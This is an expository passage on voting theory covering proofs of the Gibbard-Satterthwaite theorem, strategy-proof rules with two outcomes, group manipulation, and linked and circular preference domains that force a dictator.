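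The theorem is trivial for one voter, but Sen points out that the induction cannot start there because the last part of the argument relies on the two-voter case. *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited* (2014) also starts with two voters and proceeds by induction, and it includes a simpler version for rules that treat all outcomes alike.

Merging two voters can reveal that a rule is manipulable, as Bonanno's three-voter rule with the default a shows. If voters 1 and 2 always report the same ranking, they form a majority, so the merged voter is a dictator. If the rule were strategy-proof, one of the two would then have to dictate whenever voter 3's report is fixed. But when voter 3 reports abc, the rule selects b if voters 1 and 2 both rank b first, c if both rank c first, and a otherwise. Neither voter dictates, so the rule must be manipulable, as an earlier example with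 voter 3 reporting abc showed.

### Following the option set instead

Another way to extend the proof is to fix reports one voter at a time and see which outcomes remain reachable. Weymark generalises step 1 by showing that if every voter in a group ranks x first, the outcomes the other voters can still reach depend only on x. The proof is the same as before, except that one member of the group changes her report while everyone outside the group ranks y first and x second.

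Step 2 then works for voter 1 against all the others, who report the same ranking in each of the two cases. So her report leaves the others either one outcome or the whole range. If it leaves the whole range, the same result applies to voter 2 in the reduced rule, and then to voter 3. Any group's reports therefore leave the remaining voters either one outcome or the whole range. Weymark concludes that, when each voter has a unique top on the range, the rule is *tops-only*, meaning that only these tops affect the outcome. This is because the last voter to choose also faces either one outcome or the whole range, so only her top on the range can affect what she gets.

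The proof that there is a dictator also uses step 3, this time with all the other voters ranking z first. Then either voter 1 dictates or each of her reports leaves the others the whole range. In the second case, by induction, the other n − 1 voters have a dictator for each of voter 1's reports. Her report cannot change who the dictator is, for the same reason that voter j could not transfer power from voter 1 to voter 2 above.

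*Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) uses the ranges of reduced rules more directly. Its proof shows that, for some pair of voters, everyone else's reports can be fixed so that the pair can still reach at least three outcomes. The reduced rule for this pair has a dictator, and the rest of the proof shows that this voter is also a dictator for the whole rule.

### Other proofs and the two-outcome test

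The rule "a unless both voters prefer b" satisfies every assumption of the theorem except the one about three outcomes. Any correct proof must therefore have a step that fails for this rule, and finding that step is a good way to compare proofs.

Gibbard's proof uses Arrow's theorem, an earlier result by the economist Kenneth Arrow about procedures that turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that the collective ranking always follows one particular voter if there are at least three outcomes, the procedure ranks x above y whenever every voter does, and its ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two.

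To use this, we have to build a collective ranking from a rule that selects only one outcome. In the usual construction, as Campbell and Kelly describe it, we move x and y to the top of every voter's ranking, keeping their relative order, and see which one the rule selects. The construction relies on a property of strategy-proof rules called *monotonicity*. If the rule selects x, and voters change their reports so that everything they ranked below x stays below it, the rule still selects x. Otherwise, some voter's change would move the outcome from x to another outcome w. If she ranked w above x before the change, she would gain by making it. If she ranked w below x, she still does afterwards, and would gain by undoing it.

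Monotonicity makes the construction work as follows:

- The rule must select x or y once both are on top. If it selected w, every voter could move x into first place without anything overtaking w, so w would still win. But fact 2 requires x to win when everyone ranks it first.
- The collective ranking has no cycles. Move three outcomes to the top, and suppose x wins. If any one of the other two drops back to its old place, x still wins, so x beats both of them.
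- The voter whom the collective ranking follows is a dictator for the rule. Suppose the rule selected x although she preferred some t in the range. Moving x and t to the top would leave x winning, so the collective ranking would put x above t, against her preference.

The range matters in the first of these points because fact 2 applies only to outcomes the rule can select. Moving two unreachable candidates to the top would not make either win. The collective ranking therefore covers only the range, and Arrow's theorem needs at least three outcomes there. With the two-outcome rule, the construction still gives a collective ranking, with a above b unless both voters prefer b, but Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) derives the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a computer-checked proof.

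Other proofs use monotonicity without constructing a collective ranking. Endriss (2021) derives the theorem from the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a monotonic rule is dictatorial if there are at least three outcomes and it can select each of them. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses the range only to show that the rule respects unanimity (fact 2).

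Satterthwaite's proof uses induction, and Sen counts it among the direct proofs, which do not rely on Arrow's theorem. One can show that only preferences over the range matter by changing one report at a time, a method that Campbell and Kelly trace to both Gibbard and Satterthwaite.

Philip Reny's 2001 proof uses a procedure that also proves Arrow's theorem. It starts with every voter ranking a first and b last, so a wins. The voters then raise b to the top one at a time. Once they have all done so, b must win, so at some point one voter's change switches the outcome from a to b. The rest of the proof shows that this voter is a dictator. Under the two-outcome rule, if voter 1 raises b first and voter 2 second, the outcome switches at voter 2. But voter 2 is not a dictator, because a wins whenever voter 1 prefers it. If voter 2 goes first instead, the outcome switches at voter 1. There is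 still a pivotal voter with only two outcomes, but the proof needs a third outcome to show that this voter's power does not depend on what the others have reported.

Sen's proof for two voters meets the same obstacle in a different way. It first shows that the outcome is always one of the voters' tops, and then that a voter who prevails in one disagreement prevails in all of them. *Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2025) divides the second part into seven cases. Suppose voter 1 prevails when her top is a and voter 2's is b. Under the two-outcome rule, voter 2 prevails when they exchange tops, since a wins both times. Demuynck excludes this for larger ranges by giving voter 1 the top b and voter 2 a third top z. One of the two disagreements then implies that b wins at this profile, and the other implies that z does, which is a contradiction.

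Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, calls an individual profile "dictatorial" if no voter who misses her top can change the outcome, so that each such voter's option set contains only one outcome. Every profile is dictatorial under a tops-only, strategy-proof rule. Suppose a voter who missed her top could change the outcome from x to w. If her true ranking had the same top but put w above x, a tops-only rule would still select x when she reported it, and she would gain by lying to get w.

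Every profile can be dictatorial even when the rule has no dictator. Bonifacio gives the example of a constant rule, under which nobody can change the outcome. The proof excludes constant rules by first showing that the rule being studied is *efficient*, meaning that no other outcome is ever better for everyone. But the two-outcome rule is also efficient, and all four of its profiles are dictatorial. When the voters disagree, the outcome is a, and the voter who wanted b cannot change it. That voter is voter 1 at one profile and voter 2 at the other. Bonifacio's proof uses a third outcome to show that the same voter must get her top at every profile.

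The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses groups that can block one outcome by all preferring another. When the range has at least three outcomes, these groups form an *ultrafilter*. Among other things, this means that whenever we divide the voters into two groups, exactly one has blocking power. With finitely many voters, the groups with blocking power are those that contain one particular voter, the dictator. Under the two-outcome rule, voter 1 and voter 2 can each block b alone, so if we put them in different groups, both groups have blocking power. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) uses groups that can secure any outcome by all ranking it first. It starts with the group of all voters and shrinks it to a single person.

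### Which preferences the proof needs

The proofs differ in how many rankings voters must be able to report. The option-set proof specifies only a voter's first and second choices, and the other outcomes can come in any order below them. In step 1, voter 2 ranks y first and x second. In step 2, he ranks v first and either w or x second. In step 3, voter 1 ranks y first and x second.

So it is enough that, for every ordered pair of outcomes in the range, voters may report at least one ranking with the first of the pair on top and the second next. Sen observes that this condition, a "free pair at the top", is also enough for the merging proof. With three outcomes it still requires all six rankings. With ten outcomes there are 3,628,800 rankings, but ninety are enough, one for each ordered pair. Limiting voters to these ninety removes almost all the lies they could tell, which ought to make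 strategy-proofness easier to achieve. Even so, the only strategy-proof rules with a range of at least three outcomes are dictatorships. (A later section asks how much further one can reduce the list.)

According to Sen, proofs through Arrow's theorem need the full set of rankings. Moving two outcomes to the top while leaving the others in order may produce a ranking that is not among the ninety. Reny's proof and a similar one by Jean-Pierre Benoît also depend on which outcomes voters put at the bottom of their rankings, as when everybody starts with b last.

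The option-set proof requires that voters' reports can be combined freely, which Campbell and Kelly's domain does not allow. It also relies on Weymark's assumption that all voters have the same set of admissible preferences. That assumption fails if people care only about their own share of private goods.

The proof can fail if a single ranking it needs is missing. Suppose a, b and c lie in that order on a line and two voters have single-peaked preferences, so the only possible rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba. The rule that selects the median of the two voters' top choices and the fixed point b is strategy-proof, can select all three outcomes, and has no dictator. If voter 1 ranks a first, she leaves voter 2 the set {a, b}, which step 2 rules out. But the contradiction in step 2 requires voter 2 to be able to rank the missing outcome c first and vary his second choice between b and a.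 He can report cba but not cab, because cab is not single-peaked.

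## Which rules are possible with only two reachable outcomes?

A rule that can select only a and b can be strategy-proof without having a dictator. With two voters, one example is the rule that selects a unless both prefer b. There are many such rules, and they all work in the same way when no voter is indifferent between a and b. Each rule specifies which groups of voters are enough to get a selected if all their members prefer it, and any group that contains one of these groups is also enough. Indifferent voters complicate this a good deal, especially when they have preferences about outcomes that the rule never selects.

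### Winning coalitions

Suppose voters have strict preferences and f is a strategy-proof rule with range {a, b}. Other outcomes may exist, but f's choice depends only on which voters prefer a to b. A set of voters is a *winning coalition* if f selects a when exactly the members of that set prefer a to b.

Adding a member to a winning coalition leaves it winning. Suppose S is winning and a voter outside S comes to prefer *a*. If the outcome then changed from *a* to *b*, she could restore *a* by repeating her old report, which strategy-proofness rules out. Since both outcomes are in the range, some coalition wins and some coalition does not. The coalition of all voters therefore wins, and the empty coalition does not.

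Conversely, take any family of coalitions that satisfies these conditions, and let the rule select a exactly when a's supporters form a coalition in the family. A voter who prefers a can lie only by leaving a's supporters, which never changes the outcome from b to a. A voter who prefers b can lie only by joining them, which never changes the outcome from a to b. Neither can gain by lying, so the rule is strategy-proof. Different families give different rules, so there are exactly as many rules as families.

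Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, credit this result for finitely many voters to Bo Larsson and Lars-Gunnar Svensson. It also holds for infinitely many voters if groups of voters, as well as individuals, cannot gain by lying.

### Counting the rules

With one voter, the only non-constant rule selects whichever outcome she prefers. With two voters, there are the four rules from the previous section:

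| Winning coalitions for a | Rule |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} | b unless both voters prefer a |
| {1} and {1, 2} | Voter 1 dictates |
| {2} and {1, 2} | Voter 2 dictates |
| {1}, {2} and {1, 2} | a unless both voters prefer b |

We can sort the eighteen rules for three voters by the support that a needs:

| Support that a needs | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| One particular voter | 3 |
| Either of two particular voters | 3 |
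| Any one voter | 1 |
| Both of two particular voters | 3 |
| One particular voter and at least one of the others | 3 |
| One particular voter, or both of the others | 3 |
| Any two voters | 1 |
| All three voters | 1 |

Only the three rules in the first row are dictatorships. The number of rules grows to 166 for four voters and 7,579 for five.

Few of these rules treat voters alike. The only ones that do are those in which a wins if at least k voters prefer it, for some k from 1 to n. Including the two constant rules, n + 2 rules treat voters alike, as Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020) point out in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*.

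### Voters who are indifferent

Suppose now that a and b are the only outcomes, but voters may also report indifference. With everyone else's reports fixed, if any of a voter's three possible reports leads to a, then reporting a preference for a must do so too, since otherwise she would have a reason to lie when she prefers a. The same holds for b. So as her report moves from preferring b, through indifference, to preferring a, the outcome either stays the same or switches once, from b to a. Any rule with this property for every voter is strategy-proof.

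The switch can come before or after the report of indifference, and its position may depend on the other voters' reports. Allowing indifference raises the number of strategy-proof rules with range {a, b} from 1 to 2 for one voter, from 4 to 18 for two, and from 18 to 978 for three.

Some of the new rules are inefficient. *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives* (Lahiri and Pramanik, 2017) includes a rule that selects a unless voter 1 strictly prefers b. The rule is strategy-proof because voter 1 has no reason to lie and the others have no influence, but it selects a even when voter 1 is indifferent and everyone else prefers b. Another rule in the paper selects a only if its supporters outnumber b's by at least h. If h = 2, the rule selects b even when one voter prefers a and everyone else is indifferent.

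With strict preferences, any strategy-proof rule with both outcomes in its range selects an outcome whenever everybody prefers it. Lahiri and Pramanik argue that efficiency is not always desirable. Voters who abstain, or choose "none of the above" on an Indian ballot, may be indifferent, and under an efficient rule one voter with a preference can decide for a million indifferent voters. A rule that keeps the status quo unless enough voters have a preference avoids this and can still be strategy-proof.

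### When an unreachable outcome decides

Voters' opinions of a third outcome c can now affect the result, even if the rule never selects c. The earlier proof that they cannot does not apply here, because a voter who is indifferent between a and b gains nothing by switching the outcome in either direction.

Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao's paper on two-valued rules gives an example with two voters. If voter 1 prefers one of a and b to the other, the outcome is the one she prefers. If she is indifferent between a and b, the outcome depends on where she ranks c. If she ranks c above both, the outcome is b. If she ranks c below both, the outcome is b when voter 2 prefers b to a, and a otherwise. If she is indifferent between all three, the outcome is a.

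| Voter 1's report | Voter 2's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a and b tied, then c | a and b tied, then c | a |
| c, then a and b tied | c, then a and b tied | b |
| a and b tied, then c | a, then b, then c | a |
| c, then a and b tied | a, then b, then c | b |

In the first two rows, both voters are indifferent between a and b, and only their opinion of c differs. In the last two, voter 2 prefers a but loses it because voter 1 likes c. The rule is still strategy-proof. If voter 1 prefers one of a and b to the other, she gets the one she prefers. Voter 2 affects the outcome only when voter 1 is indifferent between a and b and ranks both above c, and then he gets whichever of the two he prefers.

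Strategy-proofness is harder to achieve when each ballot names only one outcome. Suppose a voter likes an unreachable outcome c best, and a vote for c has the same effect as a vote for a. If she prefers b to a and her vote is decisive, she does better by naming b. Vannucci (2013), in *On two-valued nonsovereign strategy-proof voting rules*, proves that a rule with such ballots and two reachable outcomes is strategy-proof only if the voters who may name an unreachable outcome are *dummies*, whose votes never affect the result.

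### The exact condition for strategy-proofness

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, identify exactly how much influence the unreachable outcomes can have. They call the two outcomes in the range x and y, and use two conditions:

- A rule is *essentially xy-based* if it selects the same outcome at any two profiles where the same voters prefer x, the same voters prefer y, and every voter who is indifferent between x and y submits the same full ranking.
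- A rule is *essentially xy-monotonic* if x stays the outcome when support shifts towards it. Suppose the rule selects x at one profile. At a second profile, everyone who preferred x still does, nobody newly prefers y, and at least one voter has moved from y to indifference or x, or from indifference to x. Voters who are indifferent at both profiles submit the same full ranking at both. Then the rule must select x at the second profile too. The same must hold with x and y exchanged.

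The word "essentially" refers to the requirement that indifferent voters keep their full rankings. The example with c satisfies both conditions because a voter's ranking of c affects the outcome only when that voter is indifferent between a and b.

The theorem is that a rule with range {x, y} is strategy-proof if and only if it satisfies both conditions. It holds even if voters have different and very small sets of admissible preferences, as long as each voter can prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent between them, and every combination of admissible reports is allowed.

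Suppose first that both conditions hold but some voter can manipulate. Say she prefers y to x, and the outcome is x when she reports honestly but y when she lies. If her false report still ranks y above x, the outcome must still be x by the first condition. If it does not, she has moved towards x while nobody else has changed, so the outcome must still be x by the second condition. Both cases contradict the assumption that her lie produces y, so no voter can manipulate.

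For the other direction, suppose the rule is strategy-proof and selects x at the first of two profiles related as in either condition. We change the reports to those in the second profile one voter at a time. Each voter whose report changes either prefers y before the change or prefers x after it, because the only other possibility is that she is indifferent both times, and such voters keep their rankings. If her change switched the outcome from x to y, she would gain in the first case by submitting the new report and in the second by going back to the old one. Strategy-proofness rules out both, so the outcome stays x throughout. The argument for y is the same.

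### Writing the rules out

These conditions are easy to check for a given rule, but they do not show how to construct one. Several papers give explicit recipes.

In *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, Larsson and Svensson (2006) use a method called voting by extended committees. The method leaves out indifferent voters, and each possible set of remaining voters has its own family of winning coalitions. If a's supporters form one of these coalitions, a wins, and otherwise b does. If everyone is indifferent, a fixed tie-breaker applies. The families for different sets of voters must be consistent with each other. For example, a coalition that wins against some opponents must still win when one of them becomes indifferent. Lahiri and Pramanik explain that the rules this method produces are exactly the efficient strategy-proof rules for two outcomes.

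To include the inefficient rules, Lahiri and Pramanik add a family of coalitions. If the indifferent voters form one of these coalitions, a default outcome wins. Otherwise, the voters with a preference decide as before, under slightly different consistency conditions. Lahiri and Pramanik concede that these rules are "not simple to describe". When the rule treats voters alike, quotas replace the coalitions. One quota sets how many indifferent voters trigger the default, and there is another quota for each possible number of voters who have a preference.

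Basile and colleagues found a shorter description of the rules that treat voters alike, in which each rule applies several quotas in turn. With n voters and a quota of k, a wins if at least k voters prefer a, and b wins if at least n + 1 − k prefer b. If no voter is indifferent, one of these conditions is always met. If some voters are indifferent, both conditions can fail, and the rule then applies the next quota. The last quota is 0 or n + 1, which always gives a result.

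In their example, eleven voters decide whether to replace the status quo b with a. The change needs either at least five supporters, or at least two supporters and fewer than seven opponents. The quotas 5, 2 and 12 describe this rule completely. Under the first quota, a wins if at least five voters support it, and b wins if at least seven do. If neither has enough support, a wins under the second quota if at least two voters support it. Otherwise b wins, because eleven voters cannot meet the last quota. Lahiri and Pramanik's description of the same rule needs eleven numbers, one for the default and ten for the other cases.

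It follows from the quota description that there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules for n voters, including the constant ones. With eleven voters, there are 4,096 rules, compared with thirteen if nobody may be indifferent. Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof*, plot the same rules on a triangular grid, with the number of voters for a on one axis and the number for b on the other.

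None of these recipes covers unreachable outcomes. For that case, Basile and colleagues use an ordered list. Each entry names some voters, gives each of them a full ranking in which a and b tie, and specifies winning coalitions among the other voters. An entry selects a if every named voter either reports her listed ranking or prefers a to b, and a's supporters among the others form a winning coalition. The test for b is similar. The rule follows the first entry that selects an outcome, and uses a default if none does.

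The two-voter example with c needs only a default of a and two entries, both naming voter 1. In the first entry, her listed ranking puts c last, and voter 2 decides the outcome. In the second, her listed ranking puts c first, and b wins whatever voter 2 reports.

In *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022; published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2025), Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao replace the separate formulas for several classes of rules with a single one. Its main component, which they call the "character", varies with the class.

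### Manipulation by groups

When a strategy-proof rule has only two reachable outcomes, the members of a group cannot all gain by lying together, though they may be able to when more outcomes are reachable. Suppose everyone in a group prefers b, their honest reports produce a, and their joint lie produces b. If they switch to their false reports one at a time, the outcome must change from a to b at some point. The member whose switch causes that change gains by lying on her own, given the others' reports, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

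This short argument fails with three reachable outcomes, because the outcome might change from a to the third before reaching b, but the conclusion still holds. Barberà and colleagues cite their earlier paper *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010) for the result that the two requirements coincide when the range has two or three outcomes.

With four outcomes, two people can sometimes gain by lying together even when neither can gain by lying alone. Suppose two flatmates decide whether to get a dog and whether to get a piano, and they get each one if either of them asks for it. The first wants only the dog, the second wants only the piano, and each would rather have neither than both. If they are honest, they get both. If they each ask for nothing, they get neither, which each prefers. But if only the first lies, by not asking for the dog, they get just the piano, which she likes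 less than getting both. The second likewise does worse if he alone stops asking for the piano.

Berga and Moreno (2020), in *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness*, study rules that satisfy *preference reversal*. This means that whenever the outcome changes from x to y between two profiles, at least one voter has switched from preferring x to preferring y. With strict preferences, every such rule is group strategy-proof. The converse holds if the rule can select at most three outcomes, but can fail with four.

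If voters can be indifferent, it also matters whether every member of a group must gain. Barberà and colleagues distinguish three requirements:

| Requirement | What no group may be able to do |
|---|---|
| Weak group strategy-proofness | All members change their reports and all gain |
| Group strategy-proofness | All members change their reports, none loses and at least one gains |
| Strong group strategy-proofness | At least one member changes her report, none loses and at least one gains |

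Without indifference the three are equivalent. The result for ranges of two or three outcomes concerns the weak version.

A dictatorship can satisfy the weak version but not the middle one. Suppose voter 1 decides between a and b, and a wins if she is indifferent. If she is indifferent and voter 2 prefers b, both can change their reports, with voter 1 claiming to prefer b. Because b then wins, voter 2 gains and voter 1 loses nothing. The weak version allows this because voter 1 does not gain.

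A rule that selects a if everyone strictly prefers it to b, and b otherwise, satisfies the middle version but not the strong one. Suppose one voter is indifferent and everyone else prefers a, so the outcome is b. If the indifferent voter claims to prefer a, the others gain without changing their reports, which violates the strong version. A violation of the middle version requires those who gain to change their reports too. If a and b are the only outcomes, they can do so only by withdrawing their support for a, which keeps the outcome at b.

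Barberà and colleagues state this second example for any number of outcomes, but it works only with two. If there is a third outcome c and voters may report any ranking, a voter can change her report by moving c while still supporting a, so the group can violate the middle version too. Their own theorem shows that the middle and strong versions coincide whenever each voter has at least two admissible rankings with a above b and at least two with b above a.

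The strong version excludes almost every rule, including majority voting. Suppose one voter prefers a, another prefers b, a third is indifferent, and the tie-break selects a. The third voter can help the second by claiming to prefer b, which makes b win.

More generally, an indifferent voter must have no influence when others disagree, since she could otherwise help the losing side without making herself worse off. With three voters and no outcomes besides a and b, this almost determines the rule. Suppose a wins when voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 prefers b and voter 3 is indifferent. Voter 3 has no influence, so a also wins if she prefers a. If voter 1 then becomes indifferent, she has no influence either, so a still wins with only voter 3 supporting it against voter 2. Repeating this step shows that a wins every disagreement, whoever supports it.

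The result is a *veto rule*, under which any voter can block b by preferring a, or the same rule with a and b swapped. If everyone is indifferent, either outcome can win. Only four of the 978 rules for three voters are of this kind. The argument needs a third voter, so with only two, one more type of rule remains possible. Under it, voter 1 decides unless indifferent, in which case voter 2 decides, or the same with the voters swapped.

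Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, proved the result for more than two voters and called these "consensus" rules. Barberà and colleagues extended it to allow for unreachable outcomes. De Simone and Bhaskara Rao (2024), in *Two-Valued Strongly Group Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, gave a more direct proof that also covers infinitely many voters.

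*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) instead weakens the requirement, for voters with strict preferences. It assumes that a group does not know how outsiders will vote, so the group can only compare the outcomes possible if its members vote honestly with those possible if they lie. A lie is an *obvious group manipulation* if honesty could lead to an outcome that all members find worse than anything the lie could produce, or if the lie could lead to one that they all find better than anything honesty could produce.

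With two outcomes, this requirement allows more rules than strategy-proofness does. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, choose between a and b, and a wins if an odd number of them vote for it. If all voters prefer the same outcome, that outcome wins. But if a voter prefers a and exactly one other person votes for it, she gets a by voting for b, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Still, no group can tell whether voting dishonestly would help without knowing the other votes, because a single outsider can always reverse the result.

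The extra freedom disappears when a third outcome is reachable, at least for tops-only rules. If voters may report any strict ranking, the only tops-only rules without an obvious group manipulation are then dictatorships.

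## How few preferences are enough to force a dictator?

Whether a strategy-proof rule must have a dictator depends more on which rankings voters may report than on how many. For ten outcomes, the option-set proof needs only ninety rankings, and twenty are enough if they are the right ones. But if the ten outcomes lie on a line, the 512 single-peaked rankings still allow strategy-proof rules without a dictator.

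Until the last part of this section, all voters choose from the same list of rankings, any combination of reports is possible, and every outcome comes first in at least one ranking on the list.

### Linked domains

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999), in *Dictatorial Domains*, call two outcomes *connected* if voters may report a ranking with one first and the other second, and also a ranking with those two reversed. A domain is *linked* if the outcomes can be ordered so that the second is connected to the first and each later one is connected to at least two before it. If there are at least three outcomes, any strategy-proof rule that can select every outcome on a linked domain has a dictator.

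The smallest linked domains with m outcomes contain 4m − 6 rankings. The second outcome needs one connection and each of the remaining m − 2 needs two, which makes 2m − 3 connections, and each connection takes two rankings. For four outcomes, this is ten of the 24 rankings. They can begin ab, ba, ac, ca, bc, cb, ad, da, bd and db, with the last two outcomes in either order. For five outcomes, fourteen of the 120 rankings are enough.

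The single-peaked domain is not linked. The first three outcomes of a linked domain must all be connected to one another, but in the single-peaked domain only neighbours on the line are connected, and no three points on a line are all neighbours of one another.

The theorem requires the rule to be able to select every outcome. A range of three is no longer enough, as it was when voters could report any ranking. Suppose we complete the ten rankings above as follows:

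abcd, bacd, acbd, cabd, bcad, cbad, adbc, dabc, bdac, dbac.

None of these preferences puts a last among a, c and d. Suppose two voters use a rule that selects c if both prefer it to a and d, selects d if both prefer it to a and c, and selects a otherwise. When one voter favours c and the other d, the outcome is a, and either voter could change it by lying only to the other's favourite, which the liar ranks below a. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and its range has three outcomes, but it has no dictator. For a rule that never selects b, the theorem applies only if the rankings of a, c and d are themselves linked, and here c and d are not connected.

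### What remains of the option-set proof

Take two voters and call the first three outcomes a, b and c. Each pair of these is connected, so voters can report every combination of first and second place used in steps 1 to 3 of the option-set proof. Those steps still work for the part of each option set that lies inside {a, b, c}. They show that for one voter, say voter 1, whenever her top outcome is a, b or c, voter 2 can still get any of the three.

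We now add a fourth outcome d, connected to a and b. We need to show that voter 2 can also reach d, and that he can still reach everything when voter 1 ranks d first.

1. **Voter 1 ranks a first.** By the argument of step 1, whether voter 2 can reach d depends only on her top, so let her rank d second. Suppose he cannot reach d. If he ranks d first and b second, he gets b. But voter 1 could have reported d as her top too, which would have produced d, and she prefers d to b. So he can reach d. The same argument works when she ranks b first.
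2. **Voter 1 ranks c first.** Suppose voter 2 cannot reach d, and let him rank d first and a second, so that he gets a. A voter 1 whose true top is a would then gain by claiming that it is c, because an honest report lets him take d.
3. **Voter 1 ranks d first.** Suppose voter 2 cannot reach a, and let him rank a first and d second, so that he gets d. A voter 1 who truly ranks b first and d second would gain by claiming that d is her top, since otherwise he takes a. So he can reach a, and similarly b.
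4. **The other earlier outcomes.** Voter 1 still ranks d first. Suppose voter 2 can reach r but not s, and the two are connected. If he ranks s first and r second, he gets r. A voter 1 whose true top is r would then gain by claiming that it is d. So he can reach s as well, and this argument spreads along the connections to every earlier outcome.

The first point shows why d needs two connections. Voter 1's ranking uses the connection between a and d, and voter 2's ranking uses the connection between b and d.

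We can add the remaining outcomes in the same way until voter 2 can choose from the whole range whatever voter 1 reports, which makes voter 2 the dictator. For more than two voters, Aswal and colleagues merge all but one of them into a single voter. This reduction to the two-voter case requires only that every outcome comes first in some ranking.

### Two rankings for each outcome

A dictatorial domain cannot be much smaller than this. Suppose everyone who ranks c first must rank b second. The rule gives voter 1 her favourite outcome unless it is c, in which case it selects whichever of b and c voter 2 prefers. Voter 1 cannot gain by misreporting, because when she gets b instead of c, b is her second choice and no other report would get her c. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it can select every outcome and has no dictator.

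A set of rankings excludes rules of this kind only if each outcome comes first in at least two of them, with different outcomes second. With m outcomes, the set therefore needs at least 2m rankings. With three outcomes, that is all six possible rankings, so removing any one allows a rule without a dictator. Aswal and colleagues could not determine whether, in general, fewer than 4m − 6 rankings would be enough.

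Sato (2010), in *Circular domains*, showed that 2m preferences over m outcomes are enough to force a dictator. When the outcomes are arranged in a circle, a *circular domain* contains two rankings for each outcome that put it first. One ranks its clockwise neighbour second and its other neighbour last, and the other exchanges the two neighbours. The simplest circular domain consists of the rankings made by starting at any outcome and reading round the circle in either direction.

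The proof is short for this simplest case with two voters. Suppose voter 1 reports a ranking that lets voter 2 obtain some outcome v but not w, the outcome just above v in her ranking. Since v and w are neighbours on the circle, voter 2 can rank w first and v second, and he gets v. Voter 1 could have got w, which she prefers, by reporting it as her top. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so the outcomes voter 1 leaves voter 2 must form an unbroken run from the top of her ranking.

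By step 1, voter 2 can reach the same neighbours of x under both of her rankings with x first. If he can reach neither neighbour, both runs contain only x. If he can reach one, that neighbour is last in one of the two rankings, so the run for that ranking contains the whole range. That includes the other neighbour, which is last in the other ranking, so the second run contains the whole range too. Each top therefore leaves voter 2 either one outcome or the whole range. Step 3 shows that the same case holds for neighbouring tops and so, going round the circle, for all of them.

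| Outcomes | All rankings | Every choice of first and second | Smallest linked domain | Smallest circular domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 90 | 34 | 20 |

Later papers study other rings. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (2022) shows that if neighbours on a ring can exchange first and second place while the rest of the ranking stays the same, any two-voter strategy-proof rule must behave like a dictatorship on that ring. Achuthankutty and Roy (2018), in *Dictatorship on top-circular domains*, obtain Sato's theorem as a special case of theirs. They also show that letting voters report any single-peaked or any single-dipped preference on the same line forces a dictator, although neither type of preference does so by itself. Single-peaked rankings connect neighbours on the line, and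 single-dipped rankings connect its two ends, which closes the line into a ring.

*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) examines what happens if voters consider only small lies, which swap two adjacent outcomes in their true ranking. In the circular domain, each ranking lists the outcomes in order around a circle, and with four or more outcomes, no two rankings differ by just one such swap. No voter can tell a small lie, so every rule passes this weaker test, even plurality voting. The circular domain therefore forces a dictator only when the rule must also be proof against bigger lies.

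### When third place matters

Linked domains depend only on who can be first and second, but smaller domains may also depend on the lower places. Suppose two flatmates are deciding about a dog and a piano again. The outcomes are a (both), b (only the dog), c (neither) and d (only the piano), in that order round a circle. Compare two lists of eight rankings:

| First choice | Rankings read round the circle | Third and fourth place exchanged |
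|---|---|---|
| a (both) | abcd, adcb | abdc, adbc |
| b (dog) | bcda, badc | bcad, bacd |
| c (neither) | cdab, cbad | cdba, cbda |
| d (piano) | dabc, dcba | dacb, dcab |

The rankings in the middle column force a dictator. Those in the right-hand column have the same first and second places, but they allow a rule without a dictator, in which the flatmates get each item only if both ask for it. With these rankings, whether a flatmate wants the dog does not depend on whether they get the piano, and vice versa, so nobody gains by lying about either.

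The same rule is not strategy-proof with the rankings in the middle column. Suppose the first flatmate's ranking is abcd and the second asks only for the piano. If the first truthfully asks for both the dog and the piano, they get the piano alone, which she likes least. She does better by asking only for the dog, because then they get nothing, which she prefers to the piano alone.

For four outcomes, Aswal and colleagues give the exact condition for a domain to force a dictator. If each outcome is connected to at least two others and one is connected to all three, the domain is linked and so forces a dictator. If each is connected to exactly two, as here, whether the domain forces a dictator depends on where voters can rank the outcome that is opposite their first or second choice.

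Removing an outcome can also create a dictator. Suppose the flatmates may have any of the preferences in the right-hand column, but their rule must always leave them with at least one item. If we cross out c, the eight rankings reduce to all six possible rankings of a, b and d. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof rule that can select each of these three outcomes has a dictator.

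Aswal and colleagues study elections that choose a set of candidates to join a club, where a voter's opinion of one candidate does not depend on who else is elected. They prove that with at least two candidates, a strategy-proof rule that can select every set except one must have a dictator. With at least three candidates, a dictator is also unavoidable if the club sets a minimum or maximum number of winners and the rule can select every set that meets the limit. In each case, forbidding some sets makes the domain linked.

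### Budgets in whole units

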